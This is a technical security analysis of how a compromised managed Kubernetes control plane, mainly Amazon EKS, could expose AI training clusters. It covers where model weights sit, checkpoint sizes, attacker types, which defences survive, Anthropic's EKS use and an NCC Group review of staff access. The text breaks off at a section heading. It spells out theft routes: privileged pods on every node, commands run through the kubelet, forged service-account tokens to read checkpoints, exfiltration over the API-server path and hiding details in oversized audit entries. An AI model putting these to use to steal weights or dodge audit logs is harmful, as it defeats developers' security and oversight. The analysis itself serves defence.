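# Managed Kubernetes and Slurm over large AI training clusters: what a compromise of the provider's control plane would expose

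## Managed cluster control planes and where model weights sit

A managed cluster control plane is software run by a cloud provider that assigns a customer's computing jobs to machines and stores the configuration and credentials those jobs need. Companies that train large AI models rent thousands of machines, and some of the largest let the provider run this software. Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon Web Services' (AWS) Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads*. Amazon's own Nova team combines EKS with another managed service, SageMaker HyperPod. One EKS cluster can hold up to 100,000 machines, enough for 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs or 1.6 million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster* (2025).

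The main security concern is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them needs only fairly ordinary code to have the whole model. The machines that hold the weights may serve a single customer while another company operates the control plane, the software that controls those machines.

### How a large training job runs

A developer first reserves nodes, which are servers that usually have several accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) each. The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 NVIDIA GPUs over 21.9 days, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the infrastructure at length.

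A scheduler then picks nodes for the job and starts it on them. Accounts of such runs often mention two open-source programs, Kubernetes and Slurm. Kubernetes runs software across many nodes according to a stored description of the desired state, and Slurm is a job queue long used on supercomputers. Reflection wrote its own scheduler on top of Kubernetes, which ranks all workloads in strict priority order, matches them to racks and evicts lower-ranked jobs when a higher-ranked one needs the room. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model trained under Slurm, with an in-house tool that watched for faults and resubmitted the job automatically.

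Kubernetes runs programs on a node in containers, each of which packages a program with its libraries. The node downloads the container as a file called an image, so whoever chooses the image decides what code runs alongside the model weights. One or more containers that share a node and a network address make up a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules.

The job also needs data and permission to fetch it. Reflection kept its training data in Google's cloud storage and copied it to a file system shared by the cluster's nodes. To access cloud storage, a job presents a workload identity, a short-lived credential that lets it call the provider's services. Some of Reflection's credentials expired midway through a run and crashed the job.

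The job periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and usually of the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight). Checkpoints are essential because hardware fails often. Beam's pretraining went through 103 recoveries. In each, the system had to detect the fault, tear down the job, reschedule it and load the last checkpoint, and the median time to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. Recovery that fast depends on standing permissions. The scheduler must be able to put the job's image on a fresh node at any hour, and that node must be able to open the checkpoint storage. An attacker who gained those permissions could also put the image on a node and open the checkpoint storage from there.

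### Control plane and data plane

The terms "control plane" and "data plane" come from network routers, as AWS's *Control planes and data planes* explains. A router's control plane creates and distributes rules, and its data plane moves packets according to them. In a cloud, launching a server is a control plane action, in which the provider's software finds a physical host, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk volume and generates credentials. The running server and each read from its disk belong to the data plane.

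A training cluster's control plane is the software that decides what runs on which machine and holds the cluster's configuration and credentials. The data plane, which holds the model weights, consists of the machines that run the jobs, with their accelerators, memory and attached storage.

The two are divided by function, though, and are not fully separated. On Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), Google maintains several programs that run on the customer's own nodes, including the agent that starts pods, the server that supplies workload identities, the storage drivers, and the logging and monitoring agents, according to Google Cloud's published list of its responsibilities. The term "managed layer" covers every part of the control plane that the provider operates, including its agents on the customer's nodes.

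How far the managed layer extends depends on what the customer buys.

| Part of the system | Customer runs everything on rented machines | Provider runs the control plane | Provider also manages the nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, physical servers, virtualisation | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Control plane machines and the database of cluster state | Customer | Provider | Provider |
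| Node operating system and cluster agents | Customer | Customer, or shared | Provider |
| Patching and replacement of nodes | Customer | Customer, or shared | Provider |
| Access rules, container images, training code | Customer | Customer | Customer |

EKS offers the middle and right-hand arrangements. In its basic form, AWS manages the control plane machines and the state database, and a customer with self-managed nodes is responsible for the rest. Under EKS Auto Mode, the customer also hands operational control of the nodes to AWS, which configures and patches them and replaces each one after 21 days at most. A run as long as Beam's would therefore outlast every node it started on. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* describes access rules blocking customer operations that could compromise AWS's ability to run the nodes.

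Many services fall between the table's columns. With EKS's managed node groups, AWS patches, updates and scales the nodes, while the customer keeps some control over their settings. On GKE, Google hardens and patches the node operating system, and customers with standard node pools are supposed to keep automatic upgrades on. Yet Google Cloud's *Control plane security* makes the customer responsible for securing nodes. The two statements are compatible because lists like these assign duties, and they are a poor guide to what each party can do. "Customer" in the table means that the customer must do the work, but the provider's software may still be able to reach that part of the system.

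### Why reserved nodes do not imply a reserved control plane

In a dedicated cluster, the compute nodes serve a single customer. The term does not specify who runs the control plane or which other services the cluster depends on.

The large providers separate customers at this level. According to AWS's *Amazon EKS architecture*, every EKS cluster has its own control plane, with at least two API servers (the machines that receive commands for the cluster) and three database instances. GKE likewise runs each control plane on machines that serve one customer. But Google owns those machines, keeps them in a project it manages, and has a team of engineers who maintain them. An internal Google service manages the root keys of the certificate authority that the cluster's components use to authenticate one another. GKE's software also creates nodes, disks and load balancers in the customer's project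 through a service agent, an account with a role on that project. A "single tenant" control plane therefore shares no machine with another customer's control plane, but the provider still controls the machine.

Separate control planes still depend on services that many customers share. In its analysis of an accidental AWS outage, theCUBE Research noted that the availability zones in an AWS region have separate power, networks and hardware but share regional control systems, name lookup and global identity services, so a failure in those shared services can affect all the zones at once. An intruder in a shared identity service could have a similarly wide reach, and reserving nodes would not reduce it.

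The pattern also appears outside the big commercial clouds. The larger of the two models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained on 512 nodes of Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss centre CSCS, within a reservation that grew from about 150 nodes to 600. The scheduling environment, operating system and storage all changed during the project. Upgrades to the operating system and GPU driver went first to a small test partition and then to the whole cluster, including the reserved nodes. An intermediary may also manage the clusters, as Prime Intellect did for the developer Arcee in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

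### Where the weights are readable

Accelerators do arithmetic on plain numbers, so the weights have to be readable wherever the computation uses them. In a typical run they turn up in at least four places:

- Accelerator memory holds the working copy, which changes at every training step.
- Host memory, the node's ordinary RAM, can hold optimizer state that does not fit on the accelerators. The trainer in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) can move some of it there on small clusters. Host memory can also hold recent checkpoint data. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, keep compressed updates in each node's memory and in that of a neighbour in the same rack, so that a job can recover from the loss of one node without going to remote storage.
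- Checkpoint storage, such as a Lustre or Ceph file system or Amazon's S3, holds the complete model in one place, often in many successive versions.
- Local disks hold copies too, where the checkpointing software writes to them.

Reinforcement learning also puts the weights on inference servers. In this phase of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, so copies of it must run on those servers while the trainer updates the weights. Beam's inference servers pulled each new version directly from the trainer's memory and passed it to one another. They had between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs for every GPU in the trainer, so most of the GPUs with Beam's weights in memory were running inference rather than training.

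Providers normally encrypt stored data, and Google does so by default at the file-system layer. This helps protect the data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against an attacker who can start an authorised job. Training runs must be able to read their checkpoints to resume, so the storage service decrypts data for any request with the right credential, and the attacker doesn't need to see the encryption key.

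Starting such a job requires only permission to create workloads in the job's namespace, a named partition of the Kubernetes cluster. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, that permission implicitly grants access to the namespace's secrets and storage volumes, and the rights of any service account (an identity for programs) there. A customer-managed key, held in the provider's key service under an access policy the customer sets, lets the customer cut off access. But a policy that admits the training job will also admit an impostor with that job's identity.

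### The size of the prize: a worked example

Take a model with a trillion parameters (a parameter is one weight), each stored in 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 TB

This is a realistic size. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, so its weights come to about 2.1 TB.

A full checkpoint is larger. Most large runs use mixed precision: they compute with 16-bit weights but apply updates to a 32-bit master copy, so that small changes do not vanish in rounding. The common optimizer Adam also keeps two 32-bit running averages per parameter, one of the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weight) and one of its square. Han and colleagues count 2 bytes for the working weight and 12 for the rest:

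10¹² × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

The accounting goes back to *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on dividing this state among many GPUs. Some papers, such as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), give 16 bytes per parameter instead because they include 2 bytes for the gradients, which occupy memory during training but need not go into a checkpoint. The figure also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. The checkpoint formula in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) therefore gives 8 bytes of optimizer state per parameter for Muon and 12 for Adam. Using Muon would reduce the trillion-parameter checkpoint to about 10 TB.

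Now suppose that a thief can send data out at 10 Gbit/s, a modest rate for a data centre:

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Copying out the full 14 TB would take a little over three hours, but someone who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state. Transfers inside the cluster are faster, since Beam's network gave each GPU 400 Gbit/s between racks, enough to move 2 TB in 40 seconds. The slow step is therefore getting the data out of the building, and an alarm that nobody reads until the next morning would come too late to stop it.

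How much of the model an attacker finds on a single compromised node depends on how the trainer splits the weights. If it splits them evenly over 1,000 nodes, each node stores 2 GB, a thousandth of the model. Real runs often split the model less finely and keep several complete copies. Kimi K2's trainer spreads one copy over 256 GPUs, or 32 nodes of eight GPUs, so each node stores about 65 GB of weights. Adding nodes creates more copies but doesn't reduce the amount stored on each node. Arcee used groups of 128 GPUs in a cluster of 2,048, which gives 16 copies.

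Depending on how the trainer divides the work, a node can also store far fewer weights than pass through its memory. In tensor parallelism, each GPU keeps a slice of every large matrix, and in pipeline parallelism, each group of GPUs keeps a run of consecutive layers. But under both, the GPUs exchange intermediate results rather than weights, so a compromised node exposes only its own shard.

In fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores a small piece of every layer. Just before the computation reaches a layer, the GPUs perform an all-gather, exchanging pieces until each has the whole layer, which it discards after use. With N devices and a layer of size T, each device receives (N − 1)/N × T bytes, which for a thousand devices is 99.9% of the layer. Over a single pass, the entire model goes through every node, one layer at a time, and malicious code on one node could copy it. Many trainers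 combine this method with others. Beam's trainer gathered parameters during the forward pass but also split its attention and expert layers across GPUs. In such a combination, a node receives more of the model than it stores, but possibly not all of it.

None of this protects against someone who holds a scheduler or storage credential. With a scheduler credential, they can run code on every node at once or start one small job that reads the checkpoint. With a storage credential, they can read the checkpoint directly. The checkpoint is usually split into many files, because the model is sharded to fit in memory and each GPU's process writes its own shard. This doesn't keep the weights secret, because developers have tools to rearrange the shards so they can resume training on a different number of machines. The AMD team rearranges them offline.

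### Four harms and three attackers

A compromise of the managed layer could do four kinds of damage. The most obvious is that someone reads all of the weights or a usable part of them. The developer cannot undo this because it cannot recall a copy.

An attacker could also steal credentials, such as workload identities, storage keys, or the certificates used to authenticate parts of the cluster to each other. Short lifetimes limit the usefulness of a stolen credential, but they help less if the attacker can request new ones. In Kubernetes, a user with permission to request tokens can obtain them for existing service accounts.

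A third possibility is that someone alters the run's code, data, settings or checkpoints, so that the developer ends up with a different model from the one intended. Frequent restarts make this harder to notice, and a swapped image or an edited checkpoint would take effect at the next one. Beam recovered 103 times, or about once every 4.7 hours, excluding 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Beam's inference servers verified each set of weights before adopting it. This guards against a faulty transfer, but a tampered trainer could still send bad weights intact.

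Finally, an attacker could stop the run, though it might continue for a while after losing the control plane. A guide on AWS re:Post, Amazon's customer forum, recommends "static stability", which means building systems that keep running unchanged while a dependency is down, for example by setting up spare capacity in advance. Reflection's main job used 16 of the 18 nodes in each rack and left two as warm spares, but the scheduler still has to move the job onto them when a node fails. At Beam's failure rate, a run without a working scheduler would probably last a few hours.

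One possible attacker is an outsider who starts with no rights over the cluster, perhaps only an ordinary cloud account, and exploits a bug in the provider's service to gain further access.

Another attacker is a provider insider, who is either a provider operator (an employee who maintains the managed service) or somebody who has taken over an operator's account. The insider doesn't need to exploit a bug, because operators already have access. Mostly, the provider's own supervision restrains this attacker. For instance, Google's internal audit system records when its engineers log in to GKE control plane machines, so Google's staff are best placed to notice misuse. Customers have a log of calls to their cluster's API server, and a Google service called Access Transparency that logs administrative access for support purposes.

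The last attacker is a low-privileged user on the customer's side, either a researcher or contractor who may submit jobs but should not be able to read the main model's weights, or an intruder with that person's password. How far this attacker gets depends largely on how the customer has arranged the cluster. If small experiments share a namespace with the main training run, a user who can start an experiment may also be able to mount the volume that holds the checkpoints. The Kubernetes guidance is to put work that needs different levels of trust in separate namespaces, and to treat any boundary inside a single namespace as weak.

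## Amazon EKS: what a managed Kubernetes control plane can do to a training cluster

A training job submitted to Amazon EKS passes through software in two AWS accounts before it reaches a GPU. Amazon's account holds the control plane, while the customer's holds the nodes and usually the checkpoints. The customer can inspect and configure its own account, but it sees the control plane only through the commands and logs that AWS offers.

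### From a request to a running pod

The job begins as a request to the API server that describes the pods to create, including the image each will run, the GPUs and volumes it needs, and the service account whose permissions it will have.

The API server first authenticates the sender. EKS normally uses AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) to do this, and a component called the IAM Authenticator checks the sender's credential with AWS's Security Token Service. A customer can also connect its own identity provider through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed login tokens. The API server then checks whether the sender is authorized, using role-based access control (RBAC) rules that list what each user or service account may do. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip this second check, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, removing their role bindings does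 not change this.

Next, admission controllers can edit or reject the request. Some are part of the API server. Others are webhooks, small web services, often run by the customer, that the API server calls to review the request. A customer might use one to reject images from outside its own registry. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a single rejection ends the request. If no controller rejects it, the API server checks the format and writes the result to etcd, the database that holds the cluster's state.

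At this point, no pod is running, and etcd holds only a record that one should exist. The scheduler looks for pods that have no node yet, picks a node for each and sends its choice to the API server. The kubelet, an agent on every node, fetches the assignment, has the node download the image and starts the containers.

If the pod needs a volume, a storage driver attaches it to the node and mounts it in the pod. Ordinary users only submit a claim for storage, and an administrator or a control plane component creates the volume that satisfies it. A pod can use Amazon S3 without a volume, although AWS offers a driver that presents a bucket as a local directory.

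EKS also gives the pod a workload identity, in one of two ways. Both start with a token, signed by the API server, that names the pod's service account. With the older method, IAM roles for service accounts, the pod exchanges the token at the Security Token Service for temporary credentials for an IAM role. The service can check the signature because each cluster publishes its public signing keys, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports Amazon PrivateLink for the cluster OIDC endpoint* (2026). With the newer method, EKS Pod Identity, an agent on the node makes the exchange through an EKS service. In both cases, AWS relies on the API server to identify the service account correctly.

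### Two accounts and the interfaces between them

| Component | What it does | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| API server | Checks requests, records them, signs tokens | Amazon's account |
| etcd | Stores the cluster's state | Amazon's account |
| Default scheduler | Assigns pods to nodes | Amazon's account |
| Controller manager | Creates and replaces pods to match the stored description | Amazon's account |
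| Admission webhooks | Apply the customer's own checks | Usually the customer's account |
| kubelet, storage drivers, identity agent | Start pods, mount volumes, deliver credentials | The customer's nodes |

According to AWS, the API server, scheduler and controller manager run on the same machines, in a private network that EKS manages. An intruder who broke out of the scheduler's process would then be on a machine that also runs the API server. The etcd database runs on separate machines.

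EKS connects the two accounts by placing two to four network interfaces (virtual network cards) in the customer's virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside AWS. An EKS service account owns these interfaces, although they have addresses on the customer's network. According to AWS's *View Amazon EKS networking requirements for VPC and subnets*, they carry the connections from the API server to the kubelets. Administrators use those connections to read a container's logs, run commands inside it and copy files in or out. AWS's *De-mystifying cluster networking for Amazon EKS worker nodes* explains that EKS creates the interfaces even if the customer has turned off private access to the API server.

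### What full control of the API server permits

Suppose an attacker can make the API server do anything it is able to do. The attacker might be an outsider with an exploit or an insider at Amazon, although AWS restricts its staff's access to these machines and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed those restrictions. The Kubernetes guidance on RBAC is a good starting point for working out the consequences, because it describes how much access a user could gain from one carelessly granted permission. Someone who controls the API server has every permission the guidance covers.

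The most direct route to the weights in memory is a privileged pod, which has roughly the same rights over its node as the machine's administrator. An attacker could deploy one to every node at once with a malicious DaemonSet, a standard type of Kubernetes workload that runs one pod per node and that operators use for monitoring agents. From there, the attacker could read the host's memory and local disks, or insert code into the training process to make it write out the weights. In AWS's tests with 100,000 nodes, the default scheduler placed up to 500 pods per second. At that rate, placing one pod on every node would take 200 seconds, plus the time to download the image.

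The attacker may not need a new pod, because the API server can make a kubelet run a command inside a container that is already running. The trainer's container already has the weights, the checkpoint storage and the credentials. The Kubernetes permission nodes/proxy gives a user this kind of direct access to the kubelet, and requests made that way bypass admission control and the audit log.

Secrets are the passwords, tokens and keys that a cluster stores for its workloads. The API server has to decrypt them to deliver them to pods, so anyone who controls the server can read them all. They often include credentials for systems outside the cluster, such as image registries and experiment trackers.

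Checkpoints in S3 are probably easier to steal than weights in memory. The attacker can have the API server sign a token for the training job's service account, exchange it for credentials for the job's IAM role, and read the bucket without using a GPU node or disturbing the running job. If the checkpoints are on a shared file system instead, the attacker can create a volume that points to it and mount that volume in a new pod.

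Finally, the attacker can change what the job runs by using the API server to alter the image named in the job's stored description. The job will pick up the new image at its next restart. A subtler attacker might instead edit a configuration object that holds the training settings or the location of the data. The run would continue normally, and the developer would notice only by comparing the stored configuration with its own copy.

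### Control of etcd, of the scheduler, or read-only access

In an ordinary Kubernetes cluster, an attacker who controls etcd has nearly as much power as one who controls the API server. The Kubernetes guide to operating etcd equates access to it with root permission in the cluster. The other components act on whatever etcd contains, so an attacker can start a pod by writing a record for it there, bypassing the API server's checks. Customers of managed services have no direct access to etcd, so the attacker would need access from the provider's side.

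On EKS, the attacker would also have to deal with encryption. Since March 2025, EKS has encrypted every Kubernetes API object on clusters running version 1.28 or later, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS now envelope encrypts all Kubernetes API data by default* (2025). The API server encrypts records before sending them to etcd, and only the API server can decrypt the stored secrets, according to AWS's *Data encryption and secrets management*. A stolen copy of the database would therefore be ciphertext. Someone who could write to the database could still stop jobs by deleting pod records, but should need the key to forge a new pod. This protection may have a gap, because EKS turned encryption on for existing clusters that already held unencrypted records. Their API servers must have accepted such records at least during the change, and if they still do, an attacker could forge a pod without the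 key.

The encryption does not protect the checkpoints, because it does not apply to data on nodes or attached disks, according to AWS's *Default envelope encryption for all Kubernetes API Data*. A customer-supplied key adds little protection, since the API server must be able to use that key for the cluster to work.

The default scheduler has much narrower rights. It can read pod and node records, assign pods to nodes and evict them to make room for others, but its standard role does not let it create pods or read secrets. An attacker who controlled only the scheduler could easily stop a training run, but would also need a compromised node to steal anything. A kubelet can read every secret mounted on its node, so the attacker could assign the right pods to the compromised node and obtain their secrets, along with part of the model.

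Read-only access in Kubernetes can expose secrets or let a user run commands. Permission to list secrets is enough to read them, because the list includes their contents. The built-in "view" role leaves secrets out for this reason. A user with that role can still see the names of images, storage locations and service accounts, which are useful for planning an attack but do not expose any weights. The "get" permission on nodes/proxy allows a user to run commands in any pod on the node, even though "get" is normally a read permission. The Kubernetes project strengthened its warning about this in January 2026.

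### Which defences survive

The API server enforces many of a customer's usual defences, including RBAC rules, namespaces, quotas and admission webhooks, so these fail once an attacker controls it. Even if the customer runs a webhook on its own machine, the API server calls the webhook and acts on its response, and a compromised API server could skip the call. Kubernetes network policies, which restrict traffic between pods, also fail. Software on the nodes usually enforces them, but it gets the rules from the API server, where the attacker can delete them. According to AWS, every pod can communicate with every other pod when no policy is in place.

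The audit log has the same weakness because the API server produces it. A careful intruder could leave entries out.

**Storage policies** resist a control-plane compromise better because S3 enforces bucket policies, and AWS's key service enforces encryption-key policies, without consulting Kubernetes. The policies would still admit an attacker who has the training job's identity, but they can limit what the attacker can steal. If each model has its own role, for example, an intruder who takes one role's credentials cannot use them to read the other models, although one who controls the API server can request credentials for the other roles in the same cluster. A policy that forbids deletion protects old checkpoints from sabotage. A policy that accepts requests only from the customer's VPC stops the attacker from using stolen credentials on their own computer, so they have to read the data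 from inside the VPC and then find a way to get it out.

A customer can accidentally give up this protection by using AWS Controllers for Kubernetes, an EKS add-on that lets customers define S3 buckets and IAM roles as Kubernetes objects. Anyone who controls the API server can then change those definitions.

**Egress limits** restrict what can leave the customer's network. A VPC's routes, security groups and firewalls are outside Kubernetes and remain in force as long as no IAM role available to the cluster can change them. If a hostile pod tried to send 2 TB of weights to an unknown address, the firewall would block the transfer.

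However, the pod could send the weights to the API server instead. Nodes must be able to reach the API server to work, and that traffic doesn't pass through the customer's firewall. An attacker who controls the API server could receive the weights in Amazon's account and forward them over a network path that the customer cannot filter. The customer might notice the transfer in VPC Flow Logs, which, if turned on, record traffic through the network interfaces that EKS places in the customer's subnets. Those interfaces normally carry commands, status updates and logs, so a transfer of terabytes should stand out. AWS also charges customers for traffic from their nodes to the control plane, so the theft could show up on the bill, but only after the fact.

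**Image signatures** help only if the node checks them. Customers often use an admission webhook to verify that an image has a valid signature, but an attacker who controls the API server can bypass that check. Some container runtimes, the programs on a node that download and start containers, can verify signatures themselves. This would stop the attacker from introducing a new image, but they could still run commands inside a legitimate container, or start a signed image with different instructions and a checkpoint volume attached. Training images usually include Python and many libraries, which are enough to steal a checkpoint. The check on the node therefore protects better against quiet changes to the training software than against theft. The customer also has to control the check, and in EKS Auto Mode it would be part of the managed layer.

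### Routing the control plane's own traffic

Until 2026, the API server's outbound traffic left through Amazon's network. The API server could reach a customer's admission webhook or identity provider only at an address open to the internet, or over a path the customer did not manage. Since June 18, 2026, customers have been able to route these calls through the network interfaces in their VPC, where their own routes, firewalls and logs apply (AWS, *Amazon EKS now supports customer-routed control plane egress*, 2026).

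The option covers calls to webhooks, identity providers and aggregated API servers (extra API servers that customers can add to Kubernetes), plus the associated name lookups. AWS's *Amazon EKS now supports control plane egress through your VPC* gives the example of a webhook with only a private address, which the API server previously could not reach. Customers had to expose such a webhook or do without it. The API server can now also reach private identity providers, although their certificates must still come from a public certificate authority. An organisation can require the setting on all its clusters through a policy outside Kubernetes. Customers can't switch a cluster back after enabling the option.

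For a company worried about a compromised control plane, the most relevant part of AWS's *Configuring control plane egress routing* is its list of exceptions to customer-controlled routing. Traffic to etcd, the logging service and internal EKS services stays on Amazon's path, as do the IAM Authenticator's calls to the Security Token Service. Traffic between the API server and the kubelets crosses the customer's network but does not go through its firewall device.

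The option therefore protects customers from some outsiders, for example by removing a webhook from the internet. This matters because anyone who takes over a webhook that edits requests can read and alter the objects that pass through it, including image names. The option doesn't contain an intruder who already controls the API server's machine, because that machine keeps its connection to Amazon's network and EKS's software controls which traffic goes where. Cloud Native Now's *AWS Stretches Elastic Kubernetes Service to Full Private Networking* reports that Azure and Google had already avoided the public path through different network designs.

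### The redesign for 100,000 nodes

To reach the limit of 100,000 nodes that it announced in July 2025, AWS had to redesign parts of EKS. The main obstacle was etcd. Several copies of the database normally run side by side, and a majority of them must save each change before it counts. They coordinate through an algorithm called Raft, which keeps the copies consistent but slows down writes. Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi, in *Under the hood*, describe three changes:

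- AWS took the job of agreeing on and saving changes away from etcd and gave it to "journal", an internal system that Amazon had been building for more than a decade. AWS can now add copies of etcd without slowing down the vote, because there is no vote among them.
- The database itself moved from network-attached disks into memory. If a copy fails, EKS can rebuild it from snapshots and the journal.
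- The busiest types of record got etcd clusters of their own, which raised write throughput by up to five times. A later AWS talk listed nodes, pods, leases (short-lived records that components use to signal that they are alive) and events among them.

The interface to Kubernetes is unchanged. AWS tested the design with a pretraining job on all 100,000 nodes and, separately, with ten fine-tuning jobs of 10,000 nodes each. The cluster held more than 10 million objects, and etcd grew to 32 GB across its partitions.

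The redesign sends every change to the cluster through journal, another Amazon system that the customer cannot inspect. Since the API server encrypts records before storing them, journal should hold only ciphertext, and someone who broke into it would be in much the same position as the etcd attacker described above. Splitting the database also limits some breaches. For example, a breach of the events partition would not expose the pods partition. But the API server is as powerful as before, because it still reads and writes all the partitions.

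Faster operations would also help an intruder. Jeedigunta and colleagues used Karpenter, an open-source tool that adds and replaces nodes, to move all 100,000 nodes to a new machine image in about four hours. Customers need this speed to patch their machines. An attacker who could change the image setting that Karpenter reads could use the same process to replace the operating system on every node in about the same time.

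### How Anthropic uses EKS

Anthropic is the best-known user of these very large clusters. AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes* describes Anthropic's clusters as among the largest EKS clusters in production but doesn't give their size. They combine Trainium2 chips and NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary processors for preparing data. After the redesign, 90% of Anthropic's write requests to the API server finished within 15 milliseconds, up from 35%.

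Nova DasSarma, who leads infrastructure at Anthropic, said at AWS's re:Invent conference in December 2025 that EKS manages over 99% of Anthropic's capacity, apparently meaning its capacity on AWS. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, posted by Kazuya on the site DEV Community, contains a machine-generated transcript of the talk. At the time of the talk, Anthropic had been running on the new design for about six months. Its largest training job fits in one namespace and sometimes in a single StatefulSet, a Kubernetes object that describes a group of numbered pods.

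Anthropic uses the default scheduler for ordinary processor workloads and most DaemonSets, and wrote its own, called Cartographer, for large training jobs. The default scheduler considers pods one at a time, which is a poor fit for a job that can't begin until thousands of pods are in place. Cartographer considers the whole cluster, chooses nodes for an entire job and assigns all its pods together. It also accounts for the network's layout, placing parts of a job that communicate heavily near each other. DasSarma estimated that this can make a two- to threefold difference.

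Cartographer is part of the control plane because it decides what runs where, but Anthropic operates it, so it is outside the managed layer. It probably keeps a list of the jobs it has placed, which Anthropic could compare with the pods running on the nodes to look for any that should not be there. But Cartographer does not limit the API server. It reads the cluster's state from the API server and sends its decisions back there, and a compromised API server could start pods without involving it.

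Anthropic's storage design affects the analysis more than any other part of its setup. According to DasSarma, most of Anthropic's workloads read from object storage such as S3, at up to 5,000 GB per second, and few use a shared parallel file system. If Anthropic stores its checkpoints the same way, an attacker would have no checkpoint volume to mount, and access to the checkpoints would depend on the workload identity. The policies on the buckets and roles would then matter more than anything configured inside Kubernetes. Neither company has published those policies.

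### Does one very large cluster widen the damage?

AWS advises customers to divide ordinary applications into cells, so that a failure in one leaves the others running, but it makes an exception for training large models. Jeedigunta and colleagues argue that a single cluster wastes fewer accelerators, because jobs of all kinds can share one pool, and that many training frameworks are designed to work with a view of the whole cluster. DasSarma says Anthropic also prefers one large pool, shared by its internal teams, and adds a cluster when it can't engineer away a single point of failure.

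These arguments are about cost and reliability. Security consultants tend to recommend a different boundary, and Certitude's *Kubernetes RBAC Security Pitfalls* recommends separate clusters with separate nodes to isolate security domains.

Cluster size makes little difference to an attacker stealing one model's weights. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 2 TB whether it trains on 1,000 nodes or 100,000, and one stolen identity may be enough to read its checkpoint. Splitting the hardware into ten clusters would not protect that model, because the cluster that trains it would still have access to the whole model.

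The number of other workloads in the cluster matters more. A shared pool may hold the main training run, experiments on unreleased models, and inference servers, all under one API server that can sign tokens for every service account. Compromising that server would expose all of them. Sharing also gives low-privileged users an easier route to the most valuable job. A researcher who escapes a container in a small experiment might land on a node that later runs part of the main model, or that holds another team's secrets. With separate clusters, the researcher would also have to get from one API server to another.

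Separate clusters help less against an attacker who has found a flaw in EKS itself. All the clusters run the same Amazon software, so an exploit that works on one should work on the rest, although the attacker may have to repeat it on each one. SageMaker HyperPod can also run on EKS, so a customer that uses HyperPod for some jobs and plain EKS for others may still be exposed to the same flaw in both. Separate clusters also help little if one administrator's account can reach all of them.

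Availability is the clearest reason not to rely on a single cluster. If most of the etcd members fail permanently in an ordinary cluster, running pods may continue, but Kubernetes cannot start new ones. A run like Beam's, on 6,144 GPUs, might last a few hours in that state before a failure stopped it. At the same failure rate per GPU, a job that filled the largest EKS cluster, with 800,000 GPUs, would have a failure roughly every two minutes. This estimate is crude, since a job that large would need better fault tolerance, but it suggests that losing the control plane would stop the biggest jobs almost immediately.

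A reasonable tradeoff is to divide clusters by sensitivity without limiting their size. The main model could train in one very large cluster in its own AWS account, where only a small group can submit jobs, while experiments run in other clusters. The developer would be less able to move accelerators between the main training run and experiments, losing some of the efficiency that Anthropic and AWS built the large clusters to gain.

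## The NCC Group review of staff access to Amazon EKS

An Amazon employee with unrestricted access to an EKS control plane could start privileged pods, read secrets and sign tokens for a training job. AWS says no employee has such access, and in 2025 it hired the security firm NCC Group to check eight claims about how EKS prevents it. In *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service Platform Architecture Security Review*, Natesan and Leadbeater (2025) found that the design of EKS supports all eight. They considered only what AWS's own staff can do and did not test the running system.

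### How the controls should work

Administrators usually repair a server by opening a shell, a session in which they can type any command. AWS claims that its employees have no technical means of opening one on a control plane machine, or of reading, copying or altering customer content there. Many companies keep an emergency procedure for bypassing such restrictions during an outage, but Natesan and Leadbeater found none in EKS.

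Operators use internal administrative APIs that run only preapproved commands. Software checks each command and its arguments against an allowlist. Operators must log in and have permission, which they receive when they are on call and which expires afterwards. According to AWS, these APIs cannot reach customer content in the control plane or on the customer's nodes. Natesan and Leadbeater found no other way for an employee to reach a control plane machine.

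An operator who wanted a new command, such as one that printed a cluster's secrets, would have to change the administrative APIs. AWS requires more than one person to review and approve any such change. Control plane software also has to go through a deployment pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and installs new versions. AWS claims that no employee can install software any other way.

Another claim covers backups of the etcd database, which hold only ciphertext because the API server encrypts records before storing them. When an API server starts, it generates a secret seed and has AWS's key service encrypt it. It then derives a new key from the seed for each record. AWS says no employee can obtain the keys in readable form. A customer can supply the key that protects the seed. If the customer disables that key, the API server can still decrypt records until it restarts, because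 it keeps the seed in memory.

AWS logs everything that operators do through the administrative APIs. An action that reaches the cluster's API server should also appear in the customer's audit log if the customer has turned that log on. It is off by default, according to AWS's *Send control plane logs to CloudWatch Logs*. A command that runs on the control plane machine without calling the API server would appear only in AWS's internal logs.

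AWS's *Default Amazon EKS created Kubernetes roles and users* lists the account eks:support-engineer, which exists on every cluster but is not visible in the cluster's configuration. AWS describes the account's purpose only as "cluster management operations". The name suggests that staff actions are logged under this account, so a developer could set an alarm for any log entry that contains the name.

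Audit log entries also have a size limit. AWS's *Auditing and logging* (2026) warns that entries over 1 MB lose some or all of their content, although Kubernetes accepts requests of up to 1.5 MB. The log entry for a new pod includes both the request and the response, which largely repeat each other. Someone who padded a pod's description to a little over half a megabyte could probably hide some of its details, though such a large entry would look suspicious.

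### Reviewing a design and testing a system

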